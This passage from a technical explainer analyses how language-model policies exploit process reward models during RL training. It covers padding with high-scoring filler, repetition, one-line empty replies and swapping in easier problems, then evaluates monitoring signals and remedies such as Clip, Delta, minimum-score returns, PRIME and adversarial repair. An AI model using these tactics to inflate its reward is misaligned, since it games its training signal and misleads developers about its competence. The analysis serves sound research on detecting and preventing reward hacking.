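No test before training is reliable, so developers need to monitor the run itself. The most important comparison is between the PRM's reward and verified accuracy on problems that the policy doesn't train on. Changes in the form of the solutions can then show what the policy is doing.

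| Signal | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PRM reward and verified accuracy | Reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls | Overoptimization |
| Steps per solution | Steady growth | Step inflation |
| Steps per solution | Fall towards one | Empty replies, or a reward that penalizes steps |
| Tokens per step | Fall while the step count rises | The policy is splitting or padding its steps |
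| Tokens per step | Rise while the step count falls | The policy is leaving out step breaks |
| Share of solutions cut off at the length limit | Rise, especially among correct answers | Endless repetition |
| Repetition score | More solutions above 0.2, especially among correct answers | Repeated text |

The repetition score in PURE is based on how far each pair of suffixes in a solution matches before the first difference, where a suffix is the text from any given point to the end. If a sentence appears twice, the suffixes that start at the two copies match for at least the length of that sentence, so a solution stuck in a loop has many long matches. Cheng and colleagues call a solution highly repetitive if it scores above 0.2. The score does not detect repetition in different words.

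Verified accuracy is useful for monitoring even when it isn't part of the reward, but the test problems should resemble the training task. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies trained against language-model judges with known biases, such as a preference for self-praise. The hacked policies got worse on benchmarks close to their training task, but some barely declined on general ones such as Arena-Hard. The researchers suspect that the model judging Arena-Hard favours the same habits.

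### Which signals come early enough?

Growth in the number of steps can warn of overoptimization well before accuracy falls. In the *ScalePRM* example, the step count doubled while the answer stayed correct. By the time accuracy falls, the policy has already got worse.

In PURE, cut-off and repetitive solutions first appeared among correct answers only four training steps before the collapse. An average over all solutions would have hidden this change, because many wrong answers were already long and repetitive. Someone who checks the charts once a day would not see the change in time, but an automatic stop could respond within four steps. PURE saved a copy of the policy every 50 steps, so developers could have gone back to step 350.

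Comparing a PRM's average score with the policy's accuracy can reveal some problems before training starts. The two should roughly match if the PRM is meant to predict success. The Skywork PRM would have failed this check because it scored Tiwari and colleagues' untrained policy far too highly.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, describe another check that needs no training. They score the policy's first batch of attempts and compare the average scores of different kinds of action. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the untrained policy often bought the wrong product, so buying scored below average, while searching scored far above it. Training on these scores would have taught the policy to search more and buy less. The researchers therefore compared each action only with others of the same kind.

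A similar check in mathematics could compare the scores of planning steps with those of calculation steps. If the training solution that Cheng and colleagues published was typical, this check would have shown them before training that summed scores favour plans without calculations.

### A trial run before the main one

Tiwari and colleagues recommend training a policy against the PRM as a stress test before using the PRM in the main run. The test should use the same policy, problems and aggregation rule as the main run, because changing any of these can change the result. Leaving out the verified outcome reward makes the test stricter. Developers should still record accuracy and read some of the highest-scoring solutions.

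A trial of 100 training steps would take about a fifth of the compute of a 500-step run like PURE's on the Qwen2.5-Math models. It would have exposed several of the known failures, including PURE's collapse with summed scores, the early collapse in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, the empty sentence in Tiwari and colleagues' run and the substituted problems in *ScalePRM*.

The same trial would have missed PURE's failures at steps 270 and 365. A higher weight on the process reward might make such failures happen sooner, since the collapse at step 365 occurred in a run with double the normal weight.

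Testing the PRM on a smaller policy to save money can also be misleading. The PRM that failed within 50 steps with a 7-billion-parameter policy lasted several hundred steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

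## Can step scores be combined so that extra steps do not pay?

Yes, several rules stop a policy from raising its return without limit by writing more steps. Researchers have capped each step's reward, rewarded the difference between neighbouring scores, and used only the lowest step score. In training, these rules prevented or delayed the collapse that summing scores caused. But they don't change the PRM, so empty or wrong steps that it overrates can still earn a high return.

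### Length penalties and normalization

The simplest remedies come from earlier work on reward models that favoured long responses. A length penalty subtracts something from each step's score, and length normalization divides each score by the number of steps. Gao and colleagues write the two rewards as

$$r_k-k\,c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r_k}{K}$$

where $r_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$, $K$ is the number of steps and $c$ is a small constant. They describe the penalty as constant, but in their formula it grows with the position of the step, so it eventually makes any further step unprofitable. If $c$ is 0.01, repeats scoring 0.97 stop raising the return at step 97. But a 30-step solution with no padding at all then loses 4.65, almost as much as the 5 that a correct answer earns in these experiments.

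In the tests on the hand-padded baseball-card solution, the penalty could still favour all three kinds of padding, and normalization could favour repeats of the last sentence. Gao and colleagues' remedies, Clip and Delta, limited the returns of the versions with nonsense steps or a repeated middle step, and under Clip the return kept falling as the padding grew. These tests show only which text each reward favours for one problem, not what a policy would learn.

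### Clip: no reward for good steps

Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at zero:

$$\min(r_k-\eta,\;0)$$

Clip gives a step a reward of 0 if it scores above the threshold $\eta$, and a negative reward equal to its score minus $\eta$ if it scores below. If $\eta$ is 0.9, the five useful steps from the earlier example, which scored between 0.93 and 0.98, receive a total reward of 0. Adding 25 padding steps that score 0.20 lowers the total to −17.5. Adding 25 repeats that score 0.97 leaves it at 0, so Clip removes the reward for high-scoring repetition but doesn't discourage it.

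The threshold has to suit the PRM. If $\eta$ were 0.15, the padding at 0.20 would not be penalized. If the PRM predicts success, as Gao and colleagues' PRM does, even correct steps may score low on hard problems, and a high threshold would penalize them. Ten correct steps at 0.3 would then bring a total penalty of 6, more than the reward for a correct answer, so the policy would do better by giving up early.

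### Delta: each step earns its own score

Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. The last step gets no step reward, because the verified outcome reward already covers it:

$$
\text{reward for step }k=\begin{cases} r_k-r_{k+1} & \text{if } k<K-1\\ r_k & \text{if } k=K-1\\ 0 & \text{if } k=K\end{cases}
$$

When training adds up these rewards from step $k$ onward, the later scores cancel. The return from any step before the last is that step's score times the weight on step rewards, plus the reward for a correct answer. In the baker's solution, which scored 0.98, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.15, the Delta rewards are 0.91, −0.05, 0.12 and 0. They add up to 0.98 from the first step onward and 0.07 from the second. Both sums stay the same however many steps follow.

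A small incentive to add steps remains. A policy that is ready to finish can write a filler step first and collect the filler's score, say 0.20, on top of the reward for a correct answer. If a correct answer earns 5, the filler raises the expected return as long as it lowers the chance of success by less than four percentage points. On a problem the policy can't solve, there is no such risk. But the gain doesn't build up as it does when step scores are summed, because no step gets extra credit for the filler that follows it.

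Applying Clip first and then Delta closes this gap. With a threshold of 0.9, the same filler step returns 0.70 less than finishing, and even a filler step scoring 0.97 returns no more than finishing.

### Rewarding a rise in the score

A more obvious method rewards each step for how much it raises the score, $r_k-r_{k-1}$. These differences also cancel when summed, but they make a step's return the final score minus the score just before that step, instead of the step's own score.

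This resembles potential-based shaping, a method with a well-known guarantee. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked when extra rewards can guide learning without changing which policy is best. This problem was already known. In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) quotes an account of a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle earned reward for driving towards a goal but lost nothing for driving away, so it learned to circle the starting point.

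Their solution assigns a number, the potential $\Phi(s)$, to every state $s$. In a written solution, the state is the text so far. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Any policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse. This holds for any potential, even one from a very bad PRM. Other kinds of extra reward that depend on moves between states can change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that repeated bonuses for each step are especially risky because they can favour longer attempts or put off finishing.

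*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards. But over the whole attempt, these rewards add up to the same amount for every policy, so looping does not raise the total.

For tasks that end, such as writing a solution, the guarantee has a further condition. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that after $N$ moves the shaped return $U_\Phi$ is

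$$U_\Phi=U+\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

where $U$ is the original return. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the policy does, but the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on where it ends up. In Grześ's example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, entering the first earns 1,000 and entering the second earns 110, so the policy learns to choose the wrong one. The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops.

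The table shows the return from each step of the baker's solution onward, leaving out the reward for the correct answer. There is no discounting, and the score before the first step is 0.

| Step | PRM score | Sum | Delta | Rise in score | Shaping, final potential 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 24 rolls | 0.98 | 1.32 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2. 14 remain (wrong) | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.83 | −0.98 |
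| 3. 3 bags | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| 4. The answer | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.03 | −0.12 |

Rewarding each step by how much it raises the PRM's score clearly penalizes a wrong step. But the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added, so the total is just the last score, and a policy could raise it by ending on a line that the PRM scores highly. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses this cancellation to simplify training by scoring only the finished response.

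In the shaping column, each return is the negative of the score before that step, which the policy can't change by what it writes in that step or later. Padding therefore gains nothing, but a sound step and an unsound one also get the same return if both lead to the same answer. Shaping can speed up learning, especially when the potential is close to the best achievable return, so a PRM that predicts success is a natural choice. But shaping can't give the policy a lasting preference for good reasoning, which is one of the main reasons to use a PRM.

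Delta uses almost the same differences as shaping, but it reverses the sign and moves each reward one step earlier. This shift makes a step's return depend on that step's own score, and it also means the 1999 guarantee doesn't apply to Delta.

Even the exact formula may lose its guarantee in ordinary training. *TACO* (2026) rewards the rise in a model's correctness after it uses a tool, and describes this reward as potential-based. But GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of solutions, and the measured correctness only approximates the true value of a state. The paper therefore uses the theorem to support the form of the reward, but does not claim that the whole method preserves the best policy.

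### Clip and Delta in training

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct for five epochs with each remedy, combined with the verified outcome reward. The table shows accuracy on the MATH test problems.

| Training reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Verified outcome reward | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| The same plus Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| The same plus Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| The same plus Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

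Unlike the run with raw step scores, these runs did not collapse, but it is less clear whether the step scores helped. Each run's greedy accuracy differs by less than one percentage point from that of training on answers alone, and the paper reports a single result for each setting.

Results on five more Qwen models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, make a small benefit more believable. Adding step rewards with Clip and Delta raised sampled accuracy for all six models, by 1.2 points on average. Greedy accuracy rose by about 0.4 points on average but fell for one model. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts barely changed. The step rewards seem to have made the models more consistent on problems they could already solve, without helping them solve many new ones.

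### Letting the worst step set the return

PURE takes the minimum step score as the return. Cheng and colleagues reason that the worst step determines the value of a solution, and that the steps before it share the blame because they led to it. Later steps get neither credit nor blame. If $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

$$
G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\ldots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}
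$$

Existing training code adds rewards up, so Cheng and colleagues transform the scores before passing them on:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(-r_j/T)}\;r_i$$

The fraction is a softmax weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and lower scores get more weight. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step, so the sum of the transformed scores approaches the minimum step score. PURE used a temperature of 0.1.

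The solution that Cheng and colleagues published shows the effect. It has three planning steps followed by a partly wrong calculation. Summed scores gave the planning steps positive returns. The seventh step has the lowest score, −0.70. At a temperature of 0.1, the three planning steps and the first two calculation steps each get a return of −0.66, the next two get −0.58, and the last two get about −0.01. Because the planning steps now have negative returns, the update no longer encourages planning when the calculation goes wrong.

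If the policy had stopped after the plan, however, its three planning steps, which scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, would have given a return of 0.79, compared with −0.66 for attempting the problem. The minimum fixes the credit within a solution, but a solution with no calculation still gets a higher return than one with a mistake. The sum reinforced planning in every failed attempt that began with a plan, whereas the minimum could reinforce stopping early only after the policy had produced a reply that did so, which an untrained model probably does rarely. This may explain why training lasted longer with the minimum, until the reward hacking at step 270.

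Padding can also raise the softmax return a little. The return is a weighted average of the step scores, so many high-scoring steps can outweigh one that is only slightly worse. Adding 25 repeats that score 0.97 to the three planning steps raises the return from 0.79 to 0.92. The gain is limited because the average can't exceed the highest score. The same padding has almost no effect when one step is very bad, such as the one at −0.70.

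### Process rewards against checked answers

The table breaks down the results of PURE's best saved versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before training | Process rewards only | Verified answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.8% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| Minerva Math | 29.8% | 38.2% | 36.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 35.1% | 44.7% | 41.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 47.5% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
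| Average | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% |

The one-point lead in the average means little by itself, since two more correct answers on AIME would have moved the average by 1.3 points. The process-trained policy did better on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, though, and the results for the other two base models were similarly close: 45.6% against 43.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 40.3% against 40.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. (Adding a few checked answers to the process rewards did better still.)

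Runs with process rewards needed only about 30% as many training steps. Larger updates don't explain this, because the process-only run used half the learning rate. A score for every step plausibly carries more information than one score for the whole solution. But the comparison leaves out the work of building the PRM, which learned from the human step labels in PRM800K, while the run without process rewards needed only about 8,000 final answers.

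### Averages and attention weights

Averaging the scores also limits the return, but the evidence for it as a remedy is weaker than it first appears. In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a PRM and a policy together, using solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of good reasoning. They average the process reward over each solution "to mitigate reward hacking", but they do this in the loss that trains the PRM. They don't say that they also average the reward that trains the policy.

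Averaging makes sense there because it keeps the PRM from using length as a shortcut. The PRM learns to score the example solutions above the policy's own, and if it compared totals, it could do so partly by exploiting a difference in length.

The resulting policies averaged 33.5% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 41.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 31.7% and 38.4% for policies trained on verified answers alone. But the process reward had only 5% or 10% of the weight of the outcome reward, and the PRM kept changing during training. Either could have prevented hacking without any averaging.

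Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Step-GRPO*, object that a minimum can put too much emphasis on a detour in otherwise coherent reasoning. They weight the steps with a form of attention, the mechanism that language models use to decide which parts of a text matter to each other. Each step first gets a bonus for coming early:

$$Q_i=p_i+\frac{1}{\sqrt{i+1}}$$

where $p_i$ is the score, limited to between 0 and 1, and $i$ counts steps from 0. The reward for the whole solution is then

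$$
R=\frac{1}{n\ln(n+e)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\exp(Q_iQ_j/T)}{\sum_k\exp(Q_iQ_k/T)}\;p_j
$$

The inner sum is a weighted average of the scores, computed once from each step's position. Dividing by $\ln(n+e)$ reduces the reward for solutions with many steps. At the paper's temperature of 0.3, the five useful steps receive a reward of about 0.48, and adding 25 repeated steps that each score 0.97 lowers it to 0.28.

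The formula discourages padding well but is much less effective at penalising mistakes. It gives more weight to early, high-scoring steps, the opposite of what PURE does. In the baker's solution, the first step gets most of the weight, so the weighted average of the four scores is 0.89, although their plain mean is 0.33. The reward is 0.47, compared with 0.51 for a four-step solution in which every step scores 0.98.

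Li and colleagues tested the method on two 1.5-billion-parameter models, alongside rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. Solutions grew steadily longer during training when the step scores were combined using their minimum, mean or maximum. With attention weights, solutions became shorter late in training and final accuracy was higher. The stronger model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.7% to 36.7%, while its average solution there shrank from 11,815 tokens to 2,779.

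These are good results, but they don't show that attention caused them. The reward with attention included a factor that penalizes length, and the paper doesn't say whether the comparison rewards did too. That factor alone could explain the shorter solutions.

### Turning the step rewards off in time

Another approach keeps the ordinary step rewards but uses them only early in training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes agents that edit videos with software tools. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agents kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result.

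The researchers then reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. The average score across three types of task was 0.568, close to the 0.559 for training on outcomes alone. The agent kept some habits that the process reward had encouraged, such as longer reasoning and more frequent reflection. The method depends on knowing roughly when the harm begins, which the researchers learned from the failed run. It also needs an outcome reward to train on once the process reward is gone.

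### Why a short empty reply can come out ahead

Limiting the return deals with step inflation, but several of these rules, including the minimum, can favour empty replies like those seen in training.

The table shows the total return from the step scores for two wrong responses. The first is a real attempt in five steps, which score 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.90. The second consists of two lines with no reasoning, such as a greeting and a promise to solve the problem, and each scores 0.99. The returns use a threshold of 0.9 for Clip and an exact minimum.

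| Rule | Real attempt | Two empty lines |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.00 | 1.98 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Clip | −0.55 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Attention weights | 0.46 | 0.64 |

The sum is the only rule here that scores the real attempt above the empty reply, and it does so only because the attempt has more steps. Every other rule scores the empty reply higher, by a wide margin for the minimum and a very small one for Delta. A reward of 5 for a correct answer would put the attempt ahead whenever it succeeds, but both responses here are wrong, so neither receives it.

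No rule for combining scores can catch fluent mistakes either, because it can't recover information that the scores don't contain. If a PRM gives 0.97 to a false step, Clip doesn't penalize the step, Delta gives it a return of 0.97, and the minimum comes from some lower-scoring step that may well be correct.

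## Can the process reward model itself be made harder to exploit?

A process reward model (PRM) can be made harder to exploit to some extent. Retraining a PRM alongside the policy can keep it accurate on the policy's newest solutions, and two redesigned PRMs have supported stable training without any answer check. Fine-tuning a PRM on known exploits made them rarer, but some large exploits still worked, and the researchers did not train a policy against the repaired PRM. Even in the stable runs, how training used the scores mattered as much as the PRM itself.

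### Updating the PRM during training

As training changes the policy, its solutions become less like the ones a fixed PRM learned from. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that the ideal remedy is to keep training the PRM on the policy's latest solutions. This requires new step labels, but human labels are too expensive to collect during a run, and estimating labels from sampled continuations takes about ten times as many samples as scoring whole solutions.

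Their method, PRIME, needs only the final answers. It relies on a result from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed that a model trained to judge whole solutions can also supply a reward for every token. For this to work, the judgement has to take the form of a ratio between two probabilities. The PRM $\pi_\phi$ is itself a language model, and the reward for a solution $y$ compares the probability that it gives to $y$ with the probability from a frozen reference model:

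$$r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is token $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The two sides are equal because a language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. Each term in the sum is the reward for one token. If the PRM gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the reward is $\beta\log 1.5$, or about $0.41\beta$. A token earns a negative reward if the PRM gives it a lower probability than the reference model does.

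To train the PRM, PRIME converts the total into a probability with the logistic function, $\sigma(r)=1/(1+e^{-r})$, and adjusts the PRM so that this probability predicts whether the final answer is correct. In each round, the policy writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the answers, and both the PRM and the policy learn from the results. The PRM, the policy and the reference model start as copies of the same model, so every token reward is zero at first. The PRM then learns only from the policy's own solutions.

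This design removes the simplest incentive to pad solutions. If the PRM estimates a 90% chance that a solution is correct, its token rewards add up to $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.2, whether the solution has 100 tokens or 1,000. Extra text raises the total only if it makes the solution look more likely to be correct. If the policy finds a style of wrong solution that the PRM overrates, the answer check marks those solutions as wrong, and the PRM's next update lowers their total reward.

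The updates can correct only mistakes that the answer check reveals, though. The baker's solution with the subtraction error has the right answer, so the PRM would learn to reward it. The answer also determines only what the total should be, not how to divide it among the steps. Zhang and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both raise this objection. When Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM this way, but without updating it alongside a policy, it scored only 32.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the Qwen team's PRM trained on human labels.

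### Did the updates make the difference?

Cui and colleagues used PRIME to train a policy based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 150,000 problems, with four solutions to each. Compared with training on final answers alone, PRIME was 2.5 times as sample-efficient and performed 6.9% better on difficult mathematics problems. The policy beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same model using a tenth of the training data.

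They conclude from their analysis that updating the PRM was key to this success. The main comparison can't establish that, because the baseline run had no step or token rewards. PRIME's advantage was also smaller in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where it averaged 44.5% on six benchmarks, against 43.7% for rewarding verified answers alone.

Later work has also trained the reward model and the policy together. *ScalePRM* describes one such method, *RL Tango* (Zha and colleagues, 2025), in which a verifier and a policy improve in parallel. *RL Tango*'s published results average 49.5% on five benchmarks, while the best *ScalePRM* run, which used a fixed PRM, averaged 48.9%. Because the two projects trained differently, the small gap is weak evidence about the value of updating the PRM. *rePIRL* also kept updating its PRM, but its process reward had a low weight, so exploiting the PRM would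 have added little to the policy's total reward.

Updating the reward model doesn't fix a bad formula for using its scores. *RL Tango* divides each step's reward by the number of steps. In *ScalePRM*, the same formula led to one-step solutions with a fixed PRM. *ScalePRM* did not test *RL Tango*, so an updated verifier might have penalized one-step solutions.

The updates also need a way to check answers that doesn't depend on the policy. *ScalePRM* tested a reward that changed along with the policy but, without an answer key, treated the most common answer among 16 solutions as correct. At first, accuracy rose about as it did with verified answers. After 150 training steps it collapsed, because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

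PRIME therefore requires a known answer to every training problem, which rules it out for tasks where a PRM would be most useful. It also requires training a second language model throughout the run. Jia and colleagues suggest their own PRM for the same purpose because it also learns only from final answers, but they have not yet trained a policy against it.

### Training on known exploits

A developer can also attack the PRM, collect the edits that fool it, and train it to score them lower. Shihab and Afrin did this with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scoring each solution by the mean of its step scores. Their earlier search had found padded solutions with wrong answers that scored higher than the correct originals.

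They split 107 grade-school problems into two groups. A search on the first 53 problems found 20 exploits, all of which added fluent checking steps to a wrong answer. The researchers then fine-tuned a small set of added weights for 60 steps, using a loss that for each exploit was

$$\max\big(0,\;S(\text{edited})-S(\text{original})+m\big)$$

where $S$ is the solution's score and $m$ is a margin, set to 0.10. The loss reaches zero only when the wrong solution scores at least 0.10 below the original. A second term discouraged changes to the scores of ordinary solutions.

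Finally, they ran a new search against the repaired PRM on the other 54 problems, with 45 edits per problem. They repeated the repair with three random seeds and the search with two. In the table, a gain is how much higher the highest-scoring wrong edit scored than the correct original.

| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems with an exploit | 0.148 | 0.037–0.074 |
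| Mean gain | 0.021 | 0.006–0.009 |
| 95th percentile of gains | 0.146 | at most 0.034 |
| Largest gain | 0.333 | 0.177–0.212 |
| Chance that a correct solution outscores a corrupted one | 0.884 | 0.915–0.935 |
| Mean squared error of the scores | 0.342 | 0.365–0.385 |

The repair reduced the number of exploited problems from eight to between two and four, though these counts are small. The largest gain fell by only 36–47%.

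Training on randomly chosen exploits worked at least as well as training on those from the organized search, which makes sense if nearly all the exploits were variations on one trick. Training on ordinary solutions alone changed nothing.

After the repair, the PRM was better at ranking correct solutions above wrong ones, but its scores were further from the truth because they rose for correct and corrupted solutions alike. This is why the last two rows of the table seem to conflict. Only the ranking matters for choosing the best of several solutions, but training can also depend on the size of the scores, for example when Clip compares each score with a fixed threshold. Anyone using a repaired PRM as a reward would need to set such thresholds again.

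An earlier version of the repair looked more successful. It only lowered the scores of known exploits, without a margin or a term to protect ordinary solutions. A new search then found one exploit, compared with 44 in the original search, and the largest gain fell from 0.294 to 0.0012. On MATH-500, the same kind of repair reduced the count from 41 to zero. However, the later version is the fairer test because it used matched searches before and after the repair.

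Shihab and Afrin did not train a policy against any of the repaired PRMs. Each new search on the 54 problems tried 2,430 edits, fewer than the solutions a PURE run samples in five training steps, and the edits came from the same families as before. They also tried new wording for the edits, but it produced too few exploits even before the repair for a useful comparison. An attacker that learns would be a harder test. Shihab and Afrin point to *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja and colleagues, 2025), in which a generator learns to write wrong steps that are increasingly hard to detect while the PRM trains on them.

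### Why repairing most exploits is not enough

It is tempting to assume that repairing 96% of the known kinds of exploit makes a PRM 96% safer. Shihab and Afrin prove that this holds at best for the average exploit. Let $\rho$ be the share of kinds that a developer has repaired and $\varepsilon$ the largest gain still possible among them. Let $U$ be the largest gain among the unrepaired kinds before the repair, and $\zeta$ the most that the repair itself made any of those worse. Then

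$$\text{average gain}\le\rho\,\varepsilon+(1-\rho)(U+\zeta)$$

$$\text{largest gain}\le\max\{\varepsilon,\;U+\zeta\}$$

The share $\rho$ appears only in the first bound. Suppose there are 25 kinds of exploit, each with a gain of 0.3, and a developer completely repairs 24 of them without affecting the last. The average gain falls from 0.3 to 0.012, but the largest gain is still 0.3. This can happen at any coverage below 100%, so coverage alone cannot guarantee a smaller worst case.

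In a simulation with 576 kinds of exploit, raising the share repaired from 55% to 82% did not make the worst remaining exploit less severe. When only one kind was left unrepaired, that exploit was still 15% as severe as the worst original one.

When a PRM will be used as a training reward, the largest gain is the more important number, because training tends to concentrate on the highest-reward exploit the policy can reach.

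A worst-case guarantee needs a measure of how different two exploits are. If every exploit lies within a distance $r$ of one that the developer has tested, and the gain can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the largest gain is at most $\varepsilon+Lr$. Shihab and Afrin tried this with rough values from their search. With up to 20 of their 25 categories tested, the formula gave 0.48, higher than any gain they had observed. The bound became small only when they assumed that all 25 had been tested, and even 25 categories are far from covering everything a language model could write. For example, their search only edited correct solutions, so it could not have produced a reply like "Thank you."

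### Tying each step's score to final success

Another approach is to change what the score means. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang and colleagues use a conditional reward model, whose stable training run appeared earlier. For each step $t$, the model estimates $h(t)$, the probability that the solution goes wrong at that step if it hasn't already. "Going wrong" here means reaching a point from which the solution will not arrive at the correct answer. The probability that it is still on track after step $t$ is then

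$$S(t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big)$$

The reward for a step is the change in the logarithm of this probability:

$$r_t=\log S(t)-\log S(t-1)=\log\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

The table works through an invented three-step solution.

| Step | $h$ | $S$ | Reward | Return from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.38 | −0.92 | −1.02 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.34 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

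The total, −1.07, is the logarithm of 0.34, the estimated chance that the whole solution succeeds. A harmless filler step has an $h$ near zero, so it gets almost no reward. A step that ruins the solution lowers its own return and that of every earlier step, but has little effect on the returns of later steps.

Zhang and colleagues derive this reward from potential-based shaping, with $\log S$ as the potential. But their main runs had no answer check, and therefore no original reward whose optimal policy the shaping could preserve. The policy's whole return was the model's own estimate of success, so a solution that the model overrates would still receive too high a return.

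The definition also doesn't count mistakes in solutions that still reach the correct final answer. During training, every step in such a solution is treated as correct, so the baker's subtraction error would be an example of a good step. The model still needs step labels to locate errors in failed solutions, and Zhang and colleagues took these from the *Math-Shepherd* data.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against several rewards. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

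| Reward | Without answer checks | With answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Verified answers only | | 43.7% |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | |
| PQM | 36.6% | |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| PRIME | | 44.5% |
| Conditional reward model | 48.5% | 49.7% |

The conditional model's lead over verified answers depends partly on AIME 2024, where the policy solved 13 of 30 problems instead of 9. Without that benchmark, the lead shrinks from 4.9 percentage points to 3.2. The two lowest results probably come from copies of the policy saved before accuracy collapsed. The ordinary PRM's 71.6% on MATH-500, for instance, nearly matches the 71.8% that the PURE team measured before training.

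One variant removed the logarithm and rewarded each step with $1-h$. The policy exploited this reward, and its average accuracy was only 36.8%. The same PRM was safe when the formula included the logarithm, although the logarithm alone did not protect the ordinary PRM.

### Writing out a check before scoring

*ScalePRM* used a 32-billion-parameter model to check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. It then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter generative PRM on written checks that agreed with the vote, so that the PRM would explain its judgement of each step.

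The explanations improved the reward. A policy trained on the overall verdict of the PRM with explanations averaged 41.1% on three benchmarks, compared with about 38% for training on verified answers, 34.0% for the PRM without explanations, and 33.5% for an ORM.

However, having the PRM write explanations did not make it hard to exploit. The policy learned to add an easier problem with or without them, and the researchers stopped this by imposing format rules outside the PRM.

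Other problems returned when the researchers used the PRM's judgements of individual steps. Their most accurate method credited only the steps judged correct in solutions that passed, and penalized only the steps judged wrong in solutions that failed. This raised the average on the three benchmarks to 44.0%. But without an added penalty on the number of steps, the step count kept growing throughout training. The PRM had trouble checking very long solutions and flagged few of their steps as wrong, so nearly every step in a solution that passed earned credit.

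Written checks are also slow. One pass through the 17,000 training problems, with 16 solutions to each, requires 272,000 critiques from a model twice the size of the policy. In their survey, Liu and colleagues list this delay among the main practical drawbacks of generative reward models and suggest lighter or staged checks where speed matters.

### How hard researchers have tested the remedies

| Remedy | Size of the test | Policy trained against the changed PRM? |
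|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 150,000 problems, 4 solutions each | Yes, while the PRM was changing |
| Repair with known exploits | 54 problems, 45 edits each, two searches | No |
| Conditional reward model | Dataset of 57,000 problems, 4 solutions each | Yes |
| *ScalePRM* | 17,000 problems, 16 solutions each | Yes, with format rules |

The three training experiments started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which may have made the PRMs look safer than they are. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a PRM held up against that model but failed against the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. The *ScalePRM* runs also limited solutions to 2,048 tokens, a quarter of the limit in PURE, which left less room for padding and repetition.

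PRIME's results don't show whether the PRM became harder to exploit or merely kept up with one policy. Researchers could test this by freezing the final PRM and training a new policy against it, preferably one based on a different model. If the new policy soon learned to exploit the PRM, the protection would have come from the constant updates, and developers would have to keep updating the PRM in every run.

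## Does tying step rewards to the checked final answer prevent exploitation?

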